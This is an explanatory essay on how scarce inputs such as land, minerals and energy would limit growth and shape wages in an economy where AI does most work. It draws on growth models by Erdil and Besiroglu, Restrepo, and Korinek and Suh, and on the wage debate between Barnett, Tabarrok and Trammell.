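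The same reasoning extends the growth formula that Trammell and Korinek derive for a fully automated economy with a fixed input, g_Y = g_A/m. If people use x% less of the resource each year, the formula becomes

g_Y = g_A/m − x.

Output grows by 18% a year if m is 0.05, technology improves by 1% a year and oil use falls by 2% a year.

Dasgupta and Heal considered other elasticities of substitution. If σ is above 1, the economy can do without the resource. If σ is below 1 and technology stands still, each unit of the resource can yield only a limited amount of output, so the total the economy can ever produce is finite. In the running example with σ = 0.5, the limit is 20 units of output per unit of M. If the stock would last 100 years at the current rate of use, it could support at most 2,000 years' worth of today's output, which an economy growing by 30% a year would produce in about 25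 years.

### How well has energy-saving technology worked?

American energy use shows how companies respond when a resource becomes expensive. *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) finds that companies can hardly replace fossil fuels in the short run but can save a lot of them in the long run. The details below come from a 2019 working paper with the same authors and title.

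Fossil fuels' share of American output was about 3% in 1949. It jumped with the oil shocks of the 1970s, fell from 1981 until the late 1990s and then rose again, closely following the price of fuel throughout. The share would have stayed constant if production were Cobb-Douglas, whereas doubling the price would double the share if companies couldn't cut their fuel use at all. The data are much closer to the second case, and Hassler and colleagues estimate a short-run elasticity close to zero.

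With an elasticity this low, the amount of fuel used per unit of output depends almost entirely on technology. Energy-saving technology hardly improved for decades before the oil shocks, then began to improve quickly. In the same period, technology that makes capital and labour more productive improved more slowly than before. This suggests that inventors and engineers shifted their efforts towards saving energy when it became expensive.

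In the paper's model, society divides a fixed amount of research between saving energy and making capital and labour more productive. The data imply that giving up 0.1 percentage points of annual growth in the productivity of capital and labour adds about 1.3 points to annual growth in energy efficiency. This trade-off determines fuel's long-run share of income. At a share of 7%, a 1.3% saving of energy is worth about as much as a 0.1% gain in everything else. If the share rises above 7%, research on saving energy becomes more valuable, so researchers do more of it, which brings the share back down. Without this response, the share would eventually rise to 100%.

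The model predicts that consumption will keep growing by about 1.9% a year, only slightly slower than in the past. In a model of the whole world, *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) finds a similar pattern of low substitution in the short run, much higher substitution in the long run and fairly stable cost shares.

The 7% is a rough estimate. Hassler and colleagues say that the trade-off between the two kinds of technology depends somewhat on which data and method they use, and that studies of particular industries suggest it is harder to shift innovation from one to the other. But they leave out new sources of energy, which would reduce the need for fossil fuels.

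A more serious problem for a fully automated economy is how fast technology would have to improve. If σ is 0.5, M's share stays constant only if technology makes M more productive at the same rate as the stock of machines and compute grows. At American growth rates, this requires improvements of a few per cent a year. If machines and compute grew by 30% a year, output per tonne of copper or per square kilometre of land would have to grow by 30% a year too. American output per unit of energy has grown by only about 2% a year since the 1970s.

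### When do ideas create increasing returns?

Ideas can also make all inputs more productive at once. Because ideas are non-rival, an economy that doubles its machines and improves its technology can more than double its output. If some of the extra output is invested in more machines and research, growth may accelerate.

Erdil and Besiroglu work out when it does. In their model, output is

Y = A × K^d,

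where K is the stock of accumulable inputs, including AI workers, and d measures returns to scale over them. With a Cobb-Douglas scarce input of weight m, d is 1 − m.

Technology, A, improves through research:

growth rate of A = constant × I^λ / A^φ,

where I is spending on research. A positive φ means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. For A to grow at a steady rate, I^λ has to grow as fast as A^φ, so A must grow λ/φ times as fast as spending on research. This ratio, r, measures the returns to research. If r is 0.32, research spending that grows by 10% a year eventually improves technology by 3.2% a year.

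Suppose people spend constant fractions of output on research and on new capital. In the long run, 1% more output then pays for 1% more research and 1% more capital. The extra research improves technology by r%, and the extra capital raises output by d%. Together they raise output by (r + d)%.

- If r + d is below 1, each round of growth pays for a smaller one, and growth fades.
- If r + d is exactly 1, growth can continue at a constant rate.
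- If r + d is above 1, each round pays for a larger one, and growth accelerates.

In the last case, output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. Erdil and Besiroglu prove this by showing that the growth rate is at least proportional to

Y^((r + d − 1)/(1/φ + d)).

The exponent is positive whenever r + d is above 1, so a larger economy grows faster.

With r at 0.32, growth accelerates if d is above 0.68. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, this means growth accelerates as long as the scarce input's weight is below 0.32. The weight in the running example is 0.05, well below that limit. If λ is 1 and φ is 3.1, each tenfold increase in output in that example eventually multiplies the growth rate by about 1.6. Without any scarce input, the figure would be about 1.7.

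The history of farming gives this argument some support. Before about 1900, more food allowed more people to survive, and more people had more ideas. World growth accelerated over thousands of years, even though land was scarce and rent made up a much larger share of income than it does today. Then families began to have fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer led to extra people, and growth stopped accelerating. The model explains both periods, but estimates of growth in the distant past are disputed, and farmers had centuries to adapt to a shortage of land.

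### Where does the estimate of 0.32 come from?

The figure comes from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They compared the growth of American productivity since the 1930s with the amount of research behind it. Productivity grew by about 1.6% a year, while the research needed to maintain a given rate of growth rose by about 5% a year. Dividing 1.6 by 5 gives 0.32.

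The calculation wrongly credits American research with all the growth in American productivity. Some came from foreign discoveries, and some from changes that had little to do with research, such as workers moving to better companies. If only half of the growth came from the research that Bloom and his colleagues counted, r would be about 0.16, and the threshold for d would rise from 0.68 to 0.84. With Cobb-Douglas production and a weight of 0.05 on M, growth would still accelerate, and would stop accelerating only if r fell below 0.05.

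Returns to research also vary widely between technologies. The same paper's figures imply an r of about 5 for the number of transistors on a chip. A single average may be a poor guide if AI changes which technologies get the most research.

The estimate also might not apply to a sudden, enormous increase in research. Research effort in the data grew by a few per cent a year, whereas AI could quickly multiply the number of researchers a thousandfold. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that extra researchers help only if they can divide a problem into useful parts, work on them at the same time and combine the results. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. The article calls this implausible, although its author still expects automated research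 to produce a technological explosion.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the estimate may be too high and that returns could fall over time. But they also argue that growth could be very fast without any improvement in technology. They calculate that the hardware to match one human brain costs about $15,000. If AI workers cost this much and people invest at least 20% of output, the economy can grow by more than 30% a year just by adding workers and machines. This argument assumes constant returns to workers and machines, however, so a scarce input would weaken it too.

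### What if the scarce input is hard to replace?

At any moment, d equals the accumulable inputs' share of income. The condition r + d > 1 is most useful if d stays constant, as it does with Cobb-Douglas production. With any other elasticity of substitution, d changes as the economy grows.

In the running example with σ = 0.5 and M fixed at 1, this share is

d = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × R),

where R is the stock of accumulable inputs relative to its starting level. The share begins at 0.95 and falls to 0.68 when R reaches 8.9. The table shows how much R can grow before this happens at other elasticities, and how much sooner it happens if the returns to research are only 0.2.

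| σ | Growth in R before r + d falls to 1 (r = 0.32) | Years at 30% growth (r = 0.32) | Growth in R before r + d falls to 1 (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.6-fold | 4 | 2.0-fold |
| 0.5 | 8.9-fold | 8 | 4.8-fold |
| 0.75 | 715-fold | 25 | 107-fold |
| 0.9 | 365 million-fold | 75 | 1.2 million-fold |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Erdil and Besiroglu think scarce inputs are unlikely (a 10% to 33% chance) to prevent explosive growth. One of their reasons is that studies of today's economies find returns to scale well above 0.68. But those studies can't show whether d will still be above 0.68 after the economy has grown tenfold. They also acknowledge that accumulable inputs could be strong complements to land or space.

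Growth continues after r + d falls to 1, and it may not slow immediately, because capital and technology take time to catch up with earlier increases in output. But the feedback gets weaker. At the start of the example, 1% more output eventually funds enough capital and research to raise output by another 1.27%. This falls to 0.6% after R has grown 50-fold and to 0.34% after it has grown 1,000-fold.

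By then output is close to its ceiling, which is 20 times starting output if technology stays fixed. Better technology (A) raises the ceiling, so output is about 20 × A and can still grow without limit. But ideas get harder to find faster than the extra output can make up for. With λ = 1 and φ = 3.1, each doubling of output takes about 4.3 times as long as the one before. If one doubling took 10 years, the next would take 43 and the one after that about 180.

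### Could research stretch the scarce input instead?

So far, new ideas have raised the productivity of all inputs equally. When M takes most of income, it makes more sense for researchers to concentrate on saving M. Let B be the amount of output-producing work that one unit of M can do, relative to the start. With σ = 0.5, output is then

Y = A / [0.95/R + 0.05/(B × M)].

Doubling B has the same effect as doubling the supply of M. If B grew as fast as R, M's share of income would stay at 5% and d would stay at 0.95, so growth could continue to accelerate.

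Slower progress only delays the change in d. If R grows by 30% a year and B by 5%, d reaches 0.68 after about 10 years instead of 8. If B grows by 20% a year, it takes 27 years.

Whether B can keep up in the long run depends on the returns to this kind of research. Once M is the main constraint, output is about 20 × A × B × M. If output grows by 1%, research spending also grows by 1%, which eventually raises A and B each by a percentage equal to its return to research. Growth will fade unless these two returns add up to at least 1.

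This condition is much harder to meet than r + d > 1 was at the start, because adding machines no longer helps. If research that stretches M had the same returns as research in general, 0.32, the sum would be 0.64 and growth would fade. Even 0.64 is probably too high, because the original 0.32 already includes some ideas that save materials and energy.

Some technologies have done much better. If research could save copper or land as readily as it has packed transistors onto chips, with returns of about 5, M would never hold growth back for long. But chip designers had a lot of room to make transistors smaller. A good electric motor already converts more than 90% of its energy into motion, so nobody can double its efficiency. The economy would have to find ways to do without the motor, or use the same energy to produce things that people value more.

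Technology can also change σ. Magnet makers stretched a scarce input when they learned to use less dysprosium after 2010. If an engineer invents a motor that needs no rare earths, the scarce input is no longer essential, because compute and ordinary materials can replace it completely. One such invention can matter more than decades of small savings, though computers will always need energy.

### What do models of automated research predict?

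Economists who model AI research reach very different conclusions about growth, mainly because they make different assumptions about where compute comes from.

**Compute grows for outside reasons.** Restrepo lets AI do scientific work as well as production, while the stock of compute grows at a constant rate, g_Q. Technology improves as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, with λ = 1, and Restrepo writes β for φ. His Proposition 10 states that output eventually grows at the rate

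g_Y = g_Q × (1 + 1/β).

If β is 3.1 and compute grows by 30% a year, technology improves by almost 10% a year and output grows by almost 40%. In this model, growth doesn't accelerate, because a richer economy doesn't build compute any faster.

Restrepo also calculates that society should devote about 12% of its compute to science in the long run. This assumes that people discount the future by 4% a year and have a risk-aversion parameter of 2, as in Korinek and Suh's calibration. An economy that starts behind in science should devote more at first.

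His model has no scarce input, but we can add M to the production of output. In the Cobb-Douglas case, output then grows at g_Q × (1 − m + 1/β). This is faster than compute grows as long as m is below 1/β, or 0.32, the same limit as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. With σ = 0.5, output eventually grows only as fast as technology, at about a third of the growth rate of compute.

**Output pays for compute.** Korinek and Suh assume that people invest part of output in new capital, which can do both production and research. Their Proposition 11 gives a condition for output to become infinite in finite time:

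Γ / [(1 − Φ) × (1 − θ)] > 1,

where Γ is the automated share of research tasks, Φ is the automated share of production tasks, and 1 − θ plays the same role as φ. The fixed number of human workers acts as the scarce input in production, with a weight of 1 − Φ. The condition is therefore r + d > 1 again, with r equal to Γ/(1 − θ) and d equal to Φ.

If 1 − θ is 3.1 and machines do all research, growth explodes once they also do 68% of production tasks. That threshold rises to 84% if machines do only half of research.

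Korinek and Suh observe that enough automation of production always leads to an explosion, however weak the returns to research. This is because the weight of human labour falls to zero as automation spreads. A scarce input's weight does not fall to zero, so adding M with a weight of 0.05 raises the two thresholds to 72% and 88%, and no amount of automation leads to an explosion if r is below 0.05.

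In their simulation, the explosion comes shortly after year 10. The simulation leaves out the fixed factor M, which stops growth in another part of their paper. They write that fixed factors will probably limit both production and research eventually, and they leave a model with both effects to others.

**Progress in one research field can speed up progress in others.** *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a feedback loop between fields. Suppose that doubling research capacity makes both software and chips 1.5 times better. If AI improves only software, the gain isn't enough to double capacity again, and progress slows. If it improves both, capacity rises by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, and progress accelerates.

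This loop works alongside the economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simulation calibrated to recent AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't prevent this if task automation advances fast enough.

Faster automation removes bottlenecks that exist because people still do some of the work, but it doesn't create more land or ore. Better software and chips increase the effective amount of compute, which is R in the running example. With σ = 0.5, even an infinite amount of R would raise output only 20-fold. The software loop could therefore produce an explosion in AI abilities without a similar explosion in output, unless the new AI systems also found ways to get more output from each unit of M.

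The table compares these assumptions in the running example, with returns to research set at 0.32 and M needed only to produce output.

| Long-run growth of output | No scarce input | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows by 30% a year for outside reasons, with no new ideas | 30% | 28.5% | Falls to zero |
| Compute grows by 30% a year for outside reasons, and AI does research | 39.6% | 38.1% | 9.6% |
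| Output pays for both compute and research | Accelerates | Accelerates | Eventually falls towards zero |

The 9.6% in the second row requires compute to keep growing by 30% a year in an economy that is growing much more slowly. Spending on compute would take up a rising share of output unless the price of compute fell by about 15% a year.

### Does research itself need scarce inputs?

Real researchers use laboratories, test equipment and energy as well as compute, but most of these models assume that AI researchers need only compute, or money that can buy anything.

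If scarce inputs are fairly easy to replace in research, needing them there slows technological progress only slightly. Suppose research uses scarce inputs, M, in a Cobb-Douglas function with a weight of 0.05. In Restrepo's model, technology would then improve 5% more slowly, at 9.2% a year instead of 9.7%.

However, if σ in research is 0.5, extra compute can raise research effort at most 20-fold. Once effort reaches that limit, each doubling of technology takes about 8.6 times as long as the one before, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Growth then fades even if compute keeps growing by 30% a year.

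Rich countries spend only about 3% of output on research, so research could expand by taking scarce inputs from other uses. If it also uses 3% of M, it could at most use about 33 times as much. With returns of 0.32, this would make technology about three times better in the long run than it would otherwise have been, but would leave no M for producing anything else.

The amount of material that research needs is probably not the main difficulty. Software research uses existing chips and electricity. Research on saving metals or land needs more physical testing, but a pilot plant uses a tiny fraction of the material that a whole industry uses, and every factory can adopt a successful design.

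Time may be a tighter limit. A crop trial takes at least a season, and engineers may have to test a new alloy for years to find out whether it cracks. AI can choose better experiments and simulate some of them, but the rest still take time. Suppose these delays keep technology from ever improving by more than 5% a year. With σ = 1 and a weight of 0.05 on M, output could still grow by up to 100% a year (g_Y = g_A/m), but with σ = 0.5 it couldn't grow faster than 5% a year in the long run.

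## What do scarce inputs do to wages?

In Restrepo's model, total wages after AGI are at least as high as they were before any automation. The proof relies on constant returns to scale in labour and compute. If production also needs land or minerals, wages can fall by anywhere from a few per cent to almost 100 per cent, while the owners of the land or minerals become much richer.

### The no-AGI zone

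Restrepo's Proposition 6 compares an AGI economy with an earlier one that had no compute. Suppose 1% of workers, with a typical mix of skills, move to a zone without AGI and return to the old methods.

- Under constant returns, they produce 1% of the old economy's output. Labour was its only input, so all of its output went to wages. The zone therefore produces 1% of the old wage bill.
- The AGI economy loses what these workers were adding to output, which is 1% of the current wage bill.
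- A competitive economy already maximises output, so moving people to the zone can't raise it. The loss must be at least as large as the gain, which means current wages are at least as high as the old ones.

This works even if nobody lives in the zone. In the earlier two-task economy, total wages were 50 without compute and 100 once computers did both tasks.

The first step of the argument depends on constant returns. With increasing returns of degree 1.2, 1% of the workforce would produce only 0.4% of the old output. With decreasing returns of degree 0.95, it would produce 1.26%, which would support the argument even better, but only if the zone had as much land and ore as the whole economy had.

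### Whose wages can still fall?

Proposition 6 is about total wages, so some workers' wages can still fall. Suppose the two-task economy has 50 office workers and 50 manual workers who can't switch jobs. Everyone earns 0.5 before computers arrive. Once computers do both tasks, each unit of compute is worth 0.25. An office worker does the work of one unit of compute and earns 0.25, while a manual worker does the work of four and earns 1. Total wages rise from 50 to 62.5, but office workers' pay halves.

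The comparison is also with an economy without compute. Thompson and colleagues consider the gains to workers "much less assured" if we start from today's partly automated economy. They cite work by David Autor and Thompson finding that wages fell when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

The two-task economy shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are 40,000 units of compute, but computers can do only office work. The 100 people all do manual work, output is 2,000 and total wages are 1,000. If AI then learns to do manual work at 4 units of compute per worker, output rises to 10,100 and total wages fall to 100. That is still twice the level without computers, as Proposition 6 requires, but 90% less than workers earned just before. A no-AGI zone couldn't restore the 1,000, because its workers would have to rent the compute that made their labour valuable.

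### Adding a scarce input

The zone would also have to compete with the AGI economy for land. Restrepo acknowledges this but adds in a footnote that the combined total of wages and returns to land and other scarce inputs would still rise.

To apply the zone argument here, suppose 1% of workers take 1% of the scarce input M with them. They can produce 1% of the old output, and the AGI economy loses 1% of current wages and 1% of M's current income. Wages and M's income combined therefore can't fall below their old level, but wages alone can.

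The running example confirms both parts. It starts with one worker, one unit of M and no compute, and M's weight stays at 0.05. We then add 999 units of compute, each of which can replace a worker.

| | Wage | M's income | Wage plus M's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before compute | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| After, with σ = 2 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| After, with σ = 1 | 0.67 | 35.4 | 36.1 |
| After, with σ = 0.5 | 0.0004 | 19.3 | 19.3 |

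The wage falls by 29% in the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1), by 5% if M is easier to replace (σ = 2), and by a factor of about 2,600 if M is harder to replace (σ = 0.5). M's income rises in every case.

A no-AGI zone can't raise the wages of workers who own no M. In the Cobb-Douglas case, renting one unit of M per worker, as in the old economy, would cost 35 times as much as the worker could produce with it. Workers would earn the most by renting a thousandth of a unit each, which would leave them with 0.67, the same as they earn outside the zone.

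### Can a larger supply of land and energy protect wages?

AGI may expand the supply of land and energy, as Restrepo expects. But in the running example, the wage depends only on the ratio of labour and compute to M, so M would also have to grow 1,000-fold to prevent any fall. If M grew tenfold, the Cobb-Douglas wage would fall by 21% instead of 29%. With σ = 0.5, it would fall 35-fold instead of 2,600-fold, which would still be disastrous for anyone living on wages.

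Better technology can also offset the fall in wages. If compute grows by 30% a year and M is fixed, technology has to improve by about 1.3% a year to keep the Cobb-Douglas wage constant. With σ = 0.5, the required improvement eventually reaches 69% a year.

### What if people can keep building machines?

The amount of compute is given in the example, but in Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed factor, people decide how many machines to build. If the automated share of tasks approaches 100% in that model, labour eventually stops being scarce and wages fall to the return on a machine (Proposition 10). Wages also start to fall at an earlier stage of automation than they would without a fixed factor, because automating a task adds less to output.

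In the calibration, the final yearly wage is 14% of the price of a machine that can replace a worker. Without an input in fixed supply, it would be 50%, because the economy would keep growing and machines would earn much more.

Combining the estimates from earlier sections, a robot would cost roughly $45,000, with $30,000 for the body and $15,000 for enough computing hardware to match a brain. If it did the same work as a person, the wage would be about $22,500 a year while the economy was growing quickly and $6,300 after growth stopped, ignoring energy and repairs. If the robot worked four times as many hours as a person, the wage after growth stopped would be about $1,600.

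The amount of M doesn't affect this final wage. If the supply of ore doubled, the return on machines would rise for a while, so investors would build more of them until it fell back to 14%. A single increase in supply therefore raises wages only temporarily. Continuing growth does raise the final wage, because investors in the model require a higher return when they expect to be richer later. Each percentage point of annual growth adds two points to the return on machines, and therefore to the wage as a share of a machine's price.

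In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell objects to another part of Korinek and Suh's work, their estimate of the wage after full automation when there is no fixed factor. He argues that we can't work out from economic theory how many machines it takes to replace a worker, so the wage could settle at almost any level. This uncertainty also affects the dollar figures above, but not the conclusion that a fixed factor lowers the return on machines and wages with it.

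### Could wages fall below subsistence?

In a January 2025 article for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett argues that wages could become too low to keep a person alive. He puts the probability at about one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125.

Barnett's short-run argument is about ordinary capital, such as factories and railways, which may grow more slowly than the number of AI workers. Each worker, human or AI, would then have less equipment. If capital has a weight of a third in a Cobb-Douglas production function, a 1,000-fold increase in the workforce with the same total equipment reduces wages by 90%. But AI could also help to build equipment and improve technology, so he thinks wages might hold up or even rise for many years.

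He expects land and energy to become the constraint in the long run. Adding workers and machines would then lower wages unless technology kept improving, which he argues it can't do forever. Even at 1% a year, productivity would rise about 10^129-fold in 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the economy would resemble the world before the Industrial Revolution, when population growth kept wages near subsistence.

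In that world, when wages fell below subsistence, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. If AI can do the same work, the floor on wages is instead the cost of running an AI system, which may be much lower than the cost of feeding a person.

How soon this could happen depends heavily on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one. The table shows when the wage in the running example would have fallen by 90% if labour and compute together grew by 30% a year while M and technology stayed the same.

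| σ | Growth in labour and compute | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44-fold | 14 |
| 0.75 | 4,500-fold | 32 |
| 1 | 10^20-fold | 176 |
| 2 | Wage never falls by more than 5% | Never |

Barnett uses the Cobb-Douglas function to explain his argument, but with a weight of only 5% on scarce inputs, it implies that wages decline very slowly. A collapse before 2045 would require scarce inputs that are much harder to replace, a larger weight on them or a long shortage of ordinary capital. People who already earn little more than subsistence could drop below it after a much smaller fall in wages.

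### Do comparative advantage and specialisation protect workers?

Barnett agrees with the common argument that people could still find work because they will always have a comparative advantage in something, but points out that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee any particular wage. People and AI systems can both gain from trade even if a person's wage is too low to buy food.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, replies that AI isn't a perfect substitute for people. Engines replaced horses because they were about 100 times better at everything horses did. An AI system might be worth 1,000 software engineers but two economists, so people could specialise where its advantage is smallest. He notes that even workers with and without college degrees aren't perfect substitutes, since the elasticity of substitution between them is just under 2.

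This reply works only while people do some tasks alone. In the two-task economy, people specialise in manual work, but once computers do some of it too, a worker is worth exactly 4 units of compute. An uneven advantage only delays the point at which people and computers become interchangeable. If a scarce input then reduces the value of compute, wages fall too.

Tabarrok also expects better technology and more capital to raise wages, as they have in the past, and people to spend much of their new income on things other people make. He recognises that greater productivity isn't enough by itself, because the price of what people produce could fall faster than their productivity rises. In his worst case, robots match people at most jobs but add little to technological progress or incomes.

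A commenter on Tabarrok's post notes that a person needs about 100 watts to stay alive. If an AI system could do everything better on 10 watts, the commenter argues, an employer could run ten of them on the same energy.

### Does cheap AI labour mean low wages?

Trammell argues that under constant returns, a kilowatt-hour that can replace a worker becomes very valuable, contrary to the comment's assumption that energy stays cheap. Power plant owners then earn a lot, but this needn't reduce what anyone else earns. Adding many cheap robots to one industry would lower wages there, because the price of its product would fall. If every industry expands together, wages don't fall in this way unless something such as land is scarce.

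He assumes only one type of capital and one type of labour when he summarises how full automation affects wages.

| Returns to scale over labour and capital | Machines can do all work but still complement people a little | Machines are perfect substitutes for people |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Unclear | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Unclear |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Barnett replied that these were almost exactly his own conditions, and that he found the conditions for a fall in wages plausible. Trammell takes no position on how likely those conditions are. He considers constant returns a reasonable approximation for an economy close to today's, since natural resources earn only a small share of income. But we can't use today's small share to predict wages after 1,000-fold growth.

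Trammell also shows that wages can fall under constant returns if machines have more than one use. Suppose one sector uses only machines, while another combines machines and workers in a Cobb-Douglas function with a weight of a third on machines. If machines become four times as productive in the first sector, investors move machines out of the second until those that remain earn four times as much as before. Each worker there then has an eighth as many machines, and wages halve.

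Workers who owned their equipment could keep using it as before, so their combined income from work and equipment wouldn't fall. The no-AGI zone therefore protects people only if they own everything they need to produce in the old way, including tools and land.

### What can a worker buy?

The wages above are measured in units of total output, but people buy particular things. In the Cobb-Douglas example, the wage falls by only 29% in terms of output, but the amount of M that a worker can rent with it falls 1,000-fold, from 19 units to 0.019. This matters for housing, which uses land directly, and for food.

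Barnett suggests that computers could compete with farms for land. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. In a sunny place, a solar farm of that size could produce 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run roughly ten of today's AI chips with their cooling. If the chips could earn more than the crops, the price of food would have to rise until farmers could afford to keep the land. Solar farms in deserts would reduce this pressure for a long time, because they don't use cropland.

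Suppose a worker spends 25% of their wage on housing, food and energy and the rest on manufactured goods and services. Relative to wages, the first group then becomes ten times more expensive and everything else ten times cheaper.

| How easily the worker can switch between the two groups | Change in living standard |
|---|---|
| Not at all | Falls by 61% |
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | Falls by 5% |
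| Fairly easily (σ = 1) | More than triples |

People can't easily replace food with cheap electronics, so the first two rows may be more realistic for basic needs. Poorer people are also more exposed because they spend a larger share of their wages on these needs. Someone who initially spends half of their wage on housing, food and energy would gain nothing even in the last row.

Manufactured goods may not become much cheaper relative to wages either. If better AI halves the compute needed for both tasks in the two-task economy, goods take half as much compute to produce, but a worker saves only half as much compute, so the wage still buys the same amount. Goods become cheaper for workers if engineers find ways to make them with less work of any kind.

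Cheaper goods can also affect the price of land through what people do with the money they save. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply and a third good that serves as money. When everyone divides the rest of their spending the same way, the rent on the fixed good rises if and only if total spending on the automated good falls.

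For example, suppose the economy has 100 units of the third good and uses 60 of them to make automated goods. People consume the other 40 and spend an equal amount on land, so total rent is 40. Automation then makes the automated goods ten times cheaper.

- If people buy 4 times as many, making them takes 24 units and rent rises to 76.
- If they buy 10 times as many, rent stays at 40.
- If they buy 15 times as many, making them takes 90 units and rent falls to 10.

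Cheap goods therefore don't always make land expensive. But Song's automated good is made without land. If data centres and factories need land too, as in the running example, they can push up rents even when people don't want larger homes.

### Who owns the scarce inputs?

Who gains depends on who owns the scarce input. If everyone in the Cobb-Douglas example owned an equal share of M, average income, excluding income from compute, would rise from 1 to 36. If 10% of people owned all of it, each of them would receive about 354 in rent, while everyone else would live on a wage of 0.67. Restrepo writes that we own land and other scarce inputs just as we own labour, but many people own no land.

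In Song's model, if people divide their remaining spending equally between land and other things, the share of land a person can use is the average of the share they own and their share of other purchasing power. Someone who owns no land but has an average amount of other purchasing power can therefore use half as much land as the average person.

A little redistribution would compensate workers, even when their wage almost disappears. In the running example, a 0.8% tax on M's income would restore the original wage if σ = 1. The required tax is about 3% if σ = 2 and 5% if σ = 0.5.

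Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare because people could live on investments, government support or charity, but he warns that they could lose their property through expropriation or revolution. Trammell thinks full automation might even reduce inequality, because governments could tax the owners of robots without discouraging anyone from working. Thompson and colleagues are less confident that the money would reach workers, because the shareholders of AGI companies might gain overwhelming political power.
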